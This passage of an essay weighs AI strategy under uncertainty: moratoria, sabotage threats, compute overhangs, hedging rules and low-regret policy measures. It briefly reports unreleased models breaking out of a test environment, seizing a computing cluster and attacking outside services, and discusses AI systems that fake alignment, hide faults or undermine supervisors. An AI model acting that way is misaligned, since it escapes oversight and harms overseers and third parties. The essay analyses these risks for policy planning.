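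Although alignment is probably easy in this example, a successful moratorium is more than four times as safe as strategic advantage, while a failed one is more than twice as dangerous. Martin and colleagues explain that failure is dangerous because slowing down only the most careful developers delays the defenses they would have built and lets others catch up. Here, trying for a moratorium is safer only if it has more than about a 63 percent chance of working. If there were an even chance that alignment was very hard, about 32 percent would be enough. The objection is right that people shouldn't plan only for the most likely level of difficulty, but it supports a moratorium only if the moratorium is likely enough to succeed.

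### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare possible futures by the disasters they might lead to. Besides a halt and a US national project, they consider "Light-Touch", in which private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention, and "Threat of Sabotage", which resembles MAIM.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
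| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate at least one risk as high in every scenario except the halt, and they consider those other three scenarios unacceptably dangerous. They give each scenario one set of ratings, whatever the size of the lead. The ratings depend on several assumptions that they list in an appendix. They assume that alignment is hard, that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, that defenses will often fail, and that China won't stand by while the United States builds superintelligence.

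The ratings would change under other assumptions. If defenses worked well, Light-Touch would be less dangerous. If China remained passive, a US national project would be less likely to start a war. Alignment difficulty would probably change the table most. Barnett and Scher think it would be about as bad if the United States built superintelligence first as if China did, because either country's AI would probably be misaligned and kill everyone. If alignment were easy, the risk of losing control would be much lower, and which country got there first would matter a great deal.

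### When is an extra variable worth adding?

Every extra variable with two possible values doubles the number of regimes. Three variables give eight regimes, but nine would give 512, far too many to plan for. A variable is worth adding only if it isn't already part of the lead, takeoff speed or offense–defense balance, and if it can change the best strategy while those three stay the same.

To test the candidate variables, suppose that one country is nine months ahead, takeoff lasts a year, attack is somewhat easier than defense, and making superintelligence safe takes 15 months unless stated otherwise. By using up its lead, the leader can have up to 21 months (12 plus 9), which is enough to finish the safety work.

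### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is the clearest candidate for a fourth variable. Nobody can tell whether a lead is long enough without knowing how long the safety research will take, which can't be inferred from the size of the lead, the takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance. If the research takes ten years instead of 15 months, using up the lead on it no longer helps, and only a long slowdown or halt would provide enough time.

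The answer also depends on how visible the failures are. If mistakes are obvious, developers can see that 15 months isn't enough and try to get more time. If AI systems pretend to be aligned, as Martin and colleagues expect at moderate difficulty, developers may finish on schedule and release an AI that isn't safe.

The time needed to solve alignment may also depend on how much is invested in it. Dickens (2026) estimates in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that research on making AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment research, and puts the probability of human extinction on the present course at 25 percent or more. More money for alignment might shorten the work, but probably not if the solution depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

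### Rivals' intentions

Worlds One and Two differ only in whether China is racing, but Sullivan and Feldman recommend very different policies for them. In World One, they consider a Manhattan Project. In World Two, they think the United States could develop AI more slowly and hold back unilaterally for safety. With a nine-month lead, a one-year pause would let a racing China overtake the United States, but the United States might lose very little by pausing if China wasn't trying to catch up.

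Part of this difference comes from the lead, since a rival that isn't racing will fall further behind. But intentions can change much faster than capabilities. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing overnight. A cautious leader should therefore measure its lead by how long the rival would need if it tried its hardest. The rival's intentions should be treated as a separate variable, because they affect how much of that lead the leader can safely use and whether a deal is possible.

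A rival's intentions are hard to judge. Panelists discussing the global risks of AGI warned against treating competition with China as a simple or symmetric race (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Sullivan and Feldman add that different Chinese institutions may pursue different goals.

A race can also start from a guess about a rival. Convergence Analysis, the group behind the comparison by Martin and colleagues, quotes Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. He said scientists began work on a weapon as terrible as the atomic bomb because their countries were at war and German scientists had very probably had the same idea.

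A rival may not cooperate even if it would prefer to. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other.

### Ability to verify

Suppose safety work takes three years and both countries want a deal. If training a dangerous model requires thousands of chips in large data centers, inspectors can find violations, and a verified slowdown can provide the three years. If a few hundred ordinary chips are enough, neither country can tell whether the other is cheating. The leader's best option may then be to use its lead for safety work, even though 21 months probably isn't long enough.

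The ability to verify what rivals are doing should be considered separately from lead size, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance. Verification resembles the offense–defense balance because it is a contest between hiding and finding, but how easily a country can hide a training run has little to do with how easily it can stop a virus or a missile. Verification also affects more than treaties, because threats of sabotage depend on seeing what rivals are doing.

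### Concentration of power

In 2025, RAND published eight possible futures that depend mainly on how centralized AGI development is. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States while other countries trail. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens U.S. rivals, especially China. These futures are mainly about power among countries, but the distribution of power inside the leading country can also change the best strategy.

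Suppose the leader completes its 15 months of safety work and builds a superintelligence that obeys instructions. If courts, lawmakers and several companies can oversee the project, spending the lead on safety may have been a good plan. If a handful of officials can secretly give the AI orders, their control of it could end democracy. In that case, a verified slowdown that keeps several developers near the frontier would be better, even if it takes longer.

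But concentration also makes it easier to use a lead to pause, because a single national project has no domestic competitor that could overtake it. We can account for this effect without a new variable by measuring each company's lead over its domestic competitors as well as over foreign ones.

The winner could still abuse its power or make a mistake that nobody can correct. Convergence Analysis raises this problem for an "AI Leviathan", a single AI system or AI-equipped agency powerful enough to keep the whole world safe from dangerous AI. If its designers got something wrong, the world might be stuck with the result. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people can't realize the benefits of AI unless they keep meaningful control over their own lives and institutions.

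This danger is greatest for strategies that put one project far ahead, such as decisive intervention or a protected lead. It is therefore more useful to require those strategies to guard against it than to add it as another dimension of every regime.

### Political will

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. According to Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using this temporary superiority to make every country disarm except the United States and its close allies. Russell thought this might take one or two brief wars. Albert Einstein objected that even a victory would require an invasion of Europe and Asia with heavy losses and would leave Western Europe in ruins. Russell and Einstein were considering the same lead and the same weapons, but a government's policy could have been very different depending on whether it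 was willing to accept that much harm.

The same is true of less violent strategies. A government willing to slow its own companies can use a nine-month national lead for nine extra months of safety work. If only a few employees of one company are worried, they may achieve more by developing precautions that take few resources and that their managers will accept, as on the lower rungs of Greenblatt's ladder.

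Still, political will is a different kind of variable. A president deciding whether to slow AI down doesn't have to forecast the president's own willingness, but a campaigner or an employee has to. It is better to work out which strategy would be best and then ask who could carry it out. (The willingness of a foreign government is already part of the rival's intentions.)

Beliefs about the original three variables also influence political will. For *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants recommended a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage, even though that response would bypass the government's usual procedures. Other RAND researchers expect incentives to keep favoring speed until countries can base their cooperation on a shared understanding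 of the risks.

### Warning events

A disaster might create that understanding. Barnett and Scher define a warning shot as an AI emergency that makes the world much more aware of the risks of advanced AI. In "The Corked Bottle", another of RAND's eight futures, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

Suppose safety work takes ten years. If an AI accident kills thousands of people early in the takeoff, governments might agree to a halt they would otherwise have rejected. If nothing goes visibly wrong, a halt may be politically impossible, and people who want one may have to settle for persuading the leader to use its nine-month lead well.

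Sullivan's experience in government supports the idea that real events matter more than predictions. In a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that AI demonstrations had made an impression on him, but that Congress generally acts only after something happens in the real world. This could be a catastrophe like September 11 or a series of smaller shocks, such as job losses in important industries.

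Another of his examples is a foreign country announcing a new military capability. That would probably make Congress want to race, so a warning event doesn't always lead to restraint. If misaligned AI systems hide their faults well, the hardest alignment problems may produce no warning.

Warning events change the best strategy mainly by changing what governments are willing to do, so they don't need to be a separate variable alongside the original three. Martin and colleagues, like Buterin, suggest choosing the events in advance. A moratorium could begin when AI can fully replace human scientists, or when a misaligned AI first deliberately causes a person's death.

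## What happens when a strategy is used under the wrong conditions?

Governments and companies have to choose a strategy before they know how long the lead is, how fast takeoff will be or whether attack is easier than defense. If they guess wrong, they may only waste money, but they could also start a war or lose control of AI.

### Intervening without enough of a lead

Suppose a leader believes it is 90 days ahead of its rival when it is only 14 days ahead. An attack that would disable the rival's AI takes 60 days to prepare, and a defense against it takes 30. The leader expects an easy win because it estimates that the rival can't have a defense until day 120. In fact, the rival has one on day 44, so the attack on day 60 fails. If the rival has been preparing the same attack, it can strike back on day 74.

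A nuclear-armed rival could retaliate without advanced AI. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could make a country confident of destroying a well-protected nuclear arsenal, partly because nobody can rehearse the attack. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't prevent retaliation, since a rival could smuggle in bombs beforehand or send them toward ports in uncrewed submarines. He adds that if both sides can break into each other's military systems, neither can be sure that a complex operation will work.

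A failed attempt would also affect countries that had no part in it. After seeing one AI project try to disarm its rivals, they might refuse to admit foreign inspectors or sign a treaty that limits their chips. And if the leader wrongly trusted its AI as well as misjudging its lead, it may have given that AI the means to overpower everyone.

### Racing for a lead that rivals can copy

Suppose the leader would reach superintelligence in six years at its present pace, and its rival would get there six months later. The leader doubles its speed, but the rival copies every advance and stays six months behind. The leader now arrives in three years and the rival in three and a half. The lead hasn't grown, and everyone, including countries that never joined the race, has lost three years for alignment research, negotiations and defenses.

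Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple payoff table to explain why a government might make this mistake. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. But the dangers of a race might reduce the 2 to 1, and doubts about whether the winner could dominate might reduce the 4 to 3. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. If it races anyway and the rival responds, both get 1 instead of 3. (Only the order of these numbers matters.)

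In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race might be safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, and that a fast, transparent race would shorten it. But a leader whose advances are easy to copy has a strong reason to hide them, so a fast race may not be transparent.

A leader can slow down again, but its rival would still have everything it had already copied. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that American companies spend 20 percent of their computing power on research and training instead of perhaps half, which he guessed would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

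### Keeping secrets when the lead is short

Secrecy can protect a durable lead, but it does little if the rival is only weeks behind or already has spies inside. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps information from lawmakers and independent researchers, who might otherwise notice that a model is dangerous.

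Occasional inspections may not solve this problem. A company could start a forbidden experiment as soon as the inspectors left, or persuade the inspectors that the experiment was harmless alignment research. Kokotajlo would rather have companies publish their research activity continuously, so that competitors and foreign governments can check it too.

A rival without good spies may be more frightened than it needs to be. If it knows only that the leader is between one and 24 months ahead, it may prepare for a 24-month lead when the actual lead is one month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a country facing a hidden project might fire missiles at the wrong data center.

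### Threatening sabotage in a fast takeoff

A government that suspects a rival is bidding for dominance can wait for better evidence in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it may have to act on the evidence it has. Suppose it thinks that letting the rival win would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project. If it must decide today and is sure an attack would work, attacking is the better choice whenever it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the project is dangerous.

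Hurrying also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example of a country with 20 large computing projects, analysts misjudged 10 percent of the harmless projects, and about two out of three alarms were false. If rushed analysts misjudged 30 percent of them, about six out of seven alarms would be false.

Each government also knows that the other may attack on evidence this weak, which gives both a reason to attack first. Either could try to destroy the weapons that threaten its data centers, or use a secret way into its rival's network before the rival finds and closes it.

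Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a low chance of success deters an attack only if the attack is expensive. A cyberattack may be cheap enough to try even if it will probably fail, and a threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous.

Still, Mueller notes that leaders usually avoid wars they know are very risky. He thinks China might even be content to let the United States build AGI first and then put it to better use than the Americans do, in which case sabotage would undermine China's own plan. But leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects a fast takeoff might attack just as early as one that expects it correctly.

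### When a slowdown collapses

An agreement that limits how people use chips but lets them keep building more creates an overhang. If the agreement ends, people can suddenly use all the extra hardware to improve AI. Writing for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then putting up huge buildings of dry tinder.

Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. According to Davidson, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

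Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using them at once. By then, more companies and countries would have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion of their own.

A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time, no matter how many chips a project has. If four weeks of the original year were spent waiting for results that nobody could speed up, the explosion would take about six weeks in 2033 and a little over four in 2040. Kokotajlo gives the example that a year might shrink to a month by 2033. Even the slower figures would leave governments very little time to respond.

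How serious the overhang is depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much danger. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, Plan A could make things much worse by supplying the missing computing power.

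The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. If each country destroyed the other's new data centers, both would be left with roughly the chips they had before the deal. The United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China might build its in Canada. Kokotajlo hopes that seizing a data center in a third country would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one near Washington.

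Davidson's biggest doubt is whether a government would carry out the attack that Plan A calls for. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear power from attacking, but under Plan A, the country that kept its promise would have to attack, knowing that it would lose its own data centers in return. It would also have to destroy the other side's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise quickly replace what the attack destroyed. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

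China would have a further reason to hesitate to carry out the threat. If neither side attacked, China would start the new race much closer to the United States than it is today, with about half as much computing power. If each side destroyed all the chips it could reach, China would have only a tenth as much, because it would have far fewer chips in protected storage than the United States. Davidson suggests making the threat more credible by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy before anyone could intervene.

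Kokotajlo accepts that one country might call the others' bluff. He wants destroying chips to be a serious loss so that nobody does it over a tariff, and he expects governments to accept that loss if they are frightened enough. He argues that if they aren't, the danger probably looks small, and the world has still gained several years of more careful work. The safeguard might stop a danger, but only if governments recognize how serious it is, and Kokotajlo's own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

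Davidson leans toward the opposite approach of stopping chip production and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this went badly, governments could still decide to build more chips, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy valuable data centers. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger numbers of familiar ones. Developers may also need the extra chips, he says, to run safer designs that use ten times as much computing power.

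A halt that also stopped chip production would leave a smaller overhang, but it would still do harm if the danger from AI turned out to be small. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that a longer delay prolongs people's exposure to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Arming attackers by accident

Suppose a government helps publish a powerful model so that every hospital and laboratory can use it for defense, and terrorists download it too. The hospitals may still be better off if defense is easier than attack, but they may not be if the model can help design a virus that spreads before anyone has a vaccine.

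Fearon worries less about states than about individuals and small groups, because states have to fear retaliation and infecting their own populations. Until now, attackers have needed to make and spread a biological weapon on a large scale, which gives police a chance to notice. A pathogen that spreads by itself would make large-scale production and distribution unnecessary.

Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders on the battlefield, because troops have to cross open ground to take territory. If so, the same general-purpose model could help a small country resist an invasion and help a terrorist start a pandemic.

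### Which mistakes can people notice and undo?

Some mistakes produce signs before the worst damage happens:

| Strategy | False premise | Consequence | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive intervention | The lead is long enough | A failed attack and retaliation | Rivals match new abilities within weeks |
| Racing for a lead | Rivals can't copy it | Everyone speeds up | The gap closes after each advance |
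| Secrecy | The lead will last | Hidden dangers and frightened rivals | Rivals already know the secrets |
| Threats of sabotage | There is time to check | Attacks on harmless projects | Governments approve attacks in advance |
| Halt or slowdown | The deal will hold | A faster race | Chips pile up while inspectors lose access |
| Spreading AI for defense | Defenders can keep up | Better-armed attackers | Attacks spread faster than fixes |

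Some mistakes are harder to reverse than others. A company that paused unnecessarily can start again, though it may have lost its lead. A hospital that bought air filters it didn't need has mostly lost money. A country that loses trust can regain it, but only slowly. But nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, and a nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence could leave nobody able to try another strategy.

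Other mistakes mainly reduce other people's options. A country that races unnecessarily leaves everyone else less time to negotiate or install defenses. An open release could make a later halt much harder to enforce.

### When strategies get in each other's way

A strategy can also fail because someone else is pursuing a different one. Convergence Analysis warns that people working on AI policy may be pursuing incompatible outcomes without saying so.

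Protecting American AI companies against theft, for example, weakens mutual threats of sabotage, because it can leave China with a choice between firing missiles and letting a dangerous project continue. The companies could weaken these threats unintentionally if they use many AI systems to find and fix their own security weaknesses, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they might. Leaving the projects vulnerable on purpose would be difficult because the industry is spread across many private companies.

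Racing for bargaining power can also prevent a deal. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and wants to be 18 months ahead before it offers China a deal. Getting there takes two years, and at that pace superintelligence arrives after 30 months, which leaves six months to negotiate and verify a deal. But the equipment for monitoring data centers takes one or two years to develop. The United States could have had it ready by starting earlier, but China might still have decided that restraint was hopeless and begun racing too. Mueller expects rivals to believe a country's actions over its words, so after two years of racing, an American promise to stop might not convince China.

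## How should strategy hedge while the variables are uncertain?

A government can choose a strategy that still works tolerably well if its guess about the lead, the takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance is wrong. The more uncertain these variables are, the more it needs to hedge.

### Where do the variables stand in late 2026?

The top American companies are so close that their order keeps changing. In July 2026, some Google staff blamed their burnout on feeling one step behind competitors, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). By late November, Google had launched four Gemini 4 models, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked one of them first in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replaced it in November.

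Estimates of China's lag behind the United States range from about seven to nine months, and estimates of the lag for open-weight models range from four to eight. All of these estimates are based on models that outsiders can test. The Institute for Progress warned in August 2026 that automated AI R&D could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it sells. If that happens, the estimates will become less reliable just as a takeoff begins.

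Evidence about takeoff speed is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. The agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although AI was automating some parts of it. Yet in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

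OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's reports could both be right, because agents can complete many tasks without speeding up the whole process by the same amount. If agents did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence about how well AI chooses research ideas. Measurements of AI progress itself also differ. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup as of August.

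Forecasts differ even more. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median date for full automation of AI R&D is the end of 2028. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. These are mostly forecasts of when a takeoff will start, not how long it will last. IFP thinks fully automated research might only keep AI improving at its present pace.

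The offense–defense balance is the hardest of the three variables to estimate. IFP reports that in July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Models can also design working viral genomes. For defense, Claude has proved security properties for 123 software libraries. These results show what AI can do for attackers and defenders, but not what an attack costs compared with a defense or how many defenders have installed security fixes.

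### How can a government choose without knowing?

Suppose a government is choosing between resilience and a deal to slow AI down. To keep the example simple, it considers only two possible worlds and gives each outcome an invented score (higher is better):

| Strategy | Slow takeoff, defense easier | Fast takeoff, offense easier |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 90 | 10 |
| Deal | 70 | 50 |

One way to choose is by expected value, which means multiplying each score by the probability of the world it applies to and adding the results. If the fast world has a 20 percent probability, resilience gets 74 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10) and the deal gets 66 (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50). If that probability is p, resilience gets 90 − 80p and the deal gets 70 − 20p, so the deal is better when p is above one third.

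Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates for 2029 fall on opposite sides of that line. The government would choose resilience if it used Erdil's 20 percent and the deal if it used Kokotajlo's 50 percent, though these are only rough substitutes because neither has forecast exactly this fast world.

A government that doesn't trust any probability estimate could use minimax regret instead, which means choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice in the same world. The deal has a regret of 20 in the slow world and 0 in the fast one, while resilience has a regret of 0 in the slow world and 40 in the fast one. Minimax regret therefore favors the deal, because its largest regret is 20 and resilience's is 40.

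This rule ignores probability. If the fast world had only a 1 percent chance, the government would still choose the deal and would give up about 19 points on average. Adding an option that the government has no intention of choosing can also change the rule's answer. Suppose an adviser adds an all-out race that scores 115 in the slow world and 0 in the fast one. The deal's largest regret rises to 45, resilience's stays at 40, and the race's is 50, so the government would switch from the deal to resilience.

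Minimax regret is therefore more useful as a check. When it gives a different answer from expected value, as it does at 20 percent, the government learns that its choice depends on a probability it may not be able to estimate well.

The government could also try to learn more before choosing. The value of information is how much it would improve the average result. If the fast world has a 20 percent chance, perfect knowledge would let the government choose resilience in the slow world and the deal in the fast one, for an average of 82 instead of 74. A test that was right 80 percent of the time would raise the average only to about 77. Information is most valuable when the choice is close. Perfect knowledge adds about 13 points if the fast world's chance is one third, but less than half a point if it is 1 percent.

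### From a base case to a hedge

Sullivan and Feldman suggest a procedure for choosing policies across their eight worlds. Policymakers begin with a base case, the world they consider most likely, and ask whether each policy makes sense there. Then they look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. Finally, they hedge by working out which policies help in several worlds, which ones they can reverse, and which would do damage if the base case is wrong. The National Security Council would run these tests, and intelligence agencies would look for evidence that the odds of each world had changed.

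In the example, a government with the slow world as its base case would choose resilience, but resilience fails the stress test because it scores only 10 in the fast world. The government could hedge by developing equipment for verifying a deal while it builds its defenses. Suppose this lowers its score by 3 points in either world but lets it switch to the deal later at full value. With perfect evidence about which world it is in, the government averages 79, compared with 74 from resilience alone. With the test that is right 80 percent of the time, it averages 74.2, so the hedge adds almost nothing unless the evidence is better than that.

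A base case is also less reliable when there are many possible worlds. If the most likely of the eight worlds has a 25 percent chance, a base case built on it has a 75 percent chance of being wrong. Sullivan and Feldman recommend preparing a plan for every world.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends choosing which world to prepare for by considering both how likely each is and how much difference one's own work would make there. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 3 percentage points in the fast world but by only half a point in the slow one, where many other people will have time to help. If the fast world has a 20 percent chance and the slow one 80 percent, preparing for the fast world reduces the overall risk by 0.6 points, and preparing for the slow one reduces it by 0.4. The researcher should therefore prepare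 for the fast world, even though it is less likely.

The dates to plan for may depend on who is planning. In a rough note, Forethought says it thinks people who can start work on preventing a takeover immediately should focus on earlier dates for automated AI R&D than people who mainly provide money, because a new field can't absorb huge sums quickly. Different people can therefore hedge for society as a whole by preparing for different futures, even though a government may have to commit to one policy.

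### Which measures are low-regret?

The easiest way to recognize a low-regret measure is to compare its downside with its benefit in the scenario where it matters. If a measure has a downside of 1 point in every scenario and a benefit of 10 points only when takeoff is fast, it is worthwhile if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10 percent.

IFP proposes 23 measures that it wants to be useful, or at least cheap, even if automated AI R&D turns out not to be dangerous. They should also address serious and irreversible harms, let people keep adopting existing AI, avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and create no regulatory powers that officials are likely to misuse. The last column of this table gives the main way each group could still lead to regret:

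| Area | Measures | Example | Possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Protect whistleblowers by law | Rivals learn from what companies publish |
| Government expertise | 3 | Give the government's AI testing center at least $84 million a year | Experts have little to do |
| Risk management | 1 | Write guidelines for rapid capability growth | The guidelines go out of date |
| Verification | 6 | Build a data center that outsiders can fully verify | Nobody signs a deal |
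| Resilience | 2 | Invest in cybersecurity and biosecurity | The attacks never come |
| A longer US lead | 7 | Close gaps in chip export controls | China races harder |
| International cooperation | 2 | Prepare verification measures with China | Talks produce nothing |

Most of these regrets are small. An unused verification device wastes some money, and better cybersecurity still protects against ordinary criminals. The seven measures to extend the US lead are harder to call low-regret. Sullivan and Feldman think that in a world where superintelligence is out of reach and breakthroughs are easy to copy, export controls might in some extreme cases hurt the United States by hindering the spread of its technology abroad. Two other measures in this group would make it easier to build data centers and supply them with electricity. That would help the economy in almost any world, but it would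 also add to the chips available if a slowdown later collapsed.

IFP would make any slowdown conditional. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research, defenses or products for customers. Even then, AI might still improve much faster than it does now. As with the trigger events that Buterin suggested, skeptics could accept such a rule. They might still argue about where to set the thresholds, because one low enough to give early warning could restrict research that turns out to be harmless.

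### Paying to keep options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology this important to the military will need some government oversight, and that building the necessary expertise takes years.

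One worry about acting too early is that governments are bad at predicting technology. The spread of personal computers made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost immediately. But governments also react too slowly to exponential growth. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 percent a year.

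AI may leave even less time. IFP cites data suggesting that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks about 35 times as long after the three years a new agency might take to hire experts and set up tests.

Winter and Bullock would therefore spend almost unlimited amounts on preparation. They argue that a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition justifies paying for a measure, even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted. This is a good argument for hiring more inspectors than seem necessary. It is weaker for new legal powers, because officials could misuse them, and Winter and Bullock also warn against counterproductive measures.

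Winter and Bullock's strategy treats not regulating as the choice that keeps options open, which is only partly true. While governments prepare, open releases and more efficient algorithms could make a later halt impossible. This risk is easier to accept if one expects a slow takeoff rather than a fast one. Winter and Bullock consider a treaty banning frontier AI bad policy, but they acknowledge that preparation would no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were already appearing.

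### Backup plans that can fail together

If a safety plan depends on eight independent assumptions, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, it has only a 43 percent chance of working. Some people concerned about AI safety therefore call for "breadth-first" plans, in which each of several measures can succeed even if the others fail. Google's 2025 safety plan has some of this breadth, because it includes both training AI not to pursue the wrong goals and limiting the harm if that training fails.

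Three independent measures that each have a 70 percent chance of preventing a disaster would all fail only 2.7 percent of the time. But if all three work in a slow takeoff and none works in a fast one, they provide no more protection than a single measure. If the chance of a fast takeoff were 30 percent, they would all fail 30 percent of the time. New vaccine factories, verification equipment and international negotiations are very different, but all take time. A backup for a fast takeoff has to be ready beforehand, such as a stockpile of masks or a shutdown mechanism already installed in chips.

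The variables are also correlated. Like Martin and colleagues, Forethought expects takeoff to be faster if full automation of AI R&D comes soon, partly because AI can improve software faster than it can expand chip production. If automation arrives by the end of 2027, an American company will very likely lead, and most governments and industries will have adopted little AI. If it arrives in 2045, China is about as likely to lead as the United States.

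A planner shouldn't estimate the three variables separately and multiply the results. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a fast takeoff and a 40 percent chance that offense dominates. If the two were independent, both would happen 16 percent of the time. If a fast takeoff raised the chance that offense dominates to 70 percent, both would happen 28 percent of the time, even with the two original estimates unchanged. Correlation can also make some combinations less likely. On Forethought's view, a very early takeoff with China in the lead is unlikely, so a plan for that case deserves less money than the separate probabilities of a very early takeoff and a Chinese lead might suggest.

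### What should make a government change strategy?

Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure how much AI research is done by AI. Companies could report how they divide spending between staff and computing power, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to undermine the people supervising them. These measures can be reliable only in combination. For example, if a company lets AI make more of its important decisions while reviewers find more defects in the AI's work, that is a stronger warning than either change alone.

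Some of the possible signals, and what a government might do in response, are:

| Signal | What it suggests | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals take longer to match each breakthrough | The lead will last | Spend more of it on safety work |
| Rivals match breakthroughs within weeks | The lead won't last | Put resilience ahead of secrecy |
| Research speeds up while companies need fewer researchers | Takeoff may be beginning | Apply limits prepared in advance |
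| Attacks regularly arrive before fixes | Offense has the advantage | Delay the release of dangerous capabilities |
| AI capabilities level off for several years | Takeoff is further away | Relax emergency measures |

A signal can also mislead. A rival may seem slow to match a breakthrough because it is keeping its best models secret. A company may employ fewer researchers because it has run out of money.

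Companies also control much of the evidence. Google DeepMind has its own thresholds for automated AI research, and as of October 2026 it said that Gemini 4 Argon hadn't reached them. The forecasting group FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027. Such a report would be useful, but a company that knew reporting would trigger a slowdown would have a reason to define the threshold narrowly. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps combined across the industry. Combined figures protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company that is far ahead.

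### Can a government pursue several strategies at once?

Resilience and a deal are mostly compatible. Installing air filters, for example, doesn't violate a limit on training runs. A government can do some of both and give up less in either world. If the scores added in proportion to effort, putting one third of the effort into resilience and two thirds into the deal would reduce the largest regret from 20 to about 13.

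Other strategies can't be combined. A country that half protects its data centers from sabotage can't expect half the benefit of protecting them and half the benefit of leaving them exposed. Racing in secret after signing a halt would destroy the trust that the halt requires. When two strategies exclude each other, it makes sense to start with the one that is easier to reverse, such as keeping a model private instead of publishing it.

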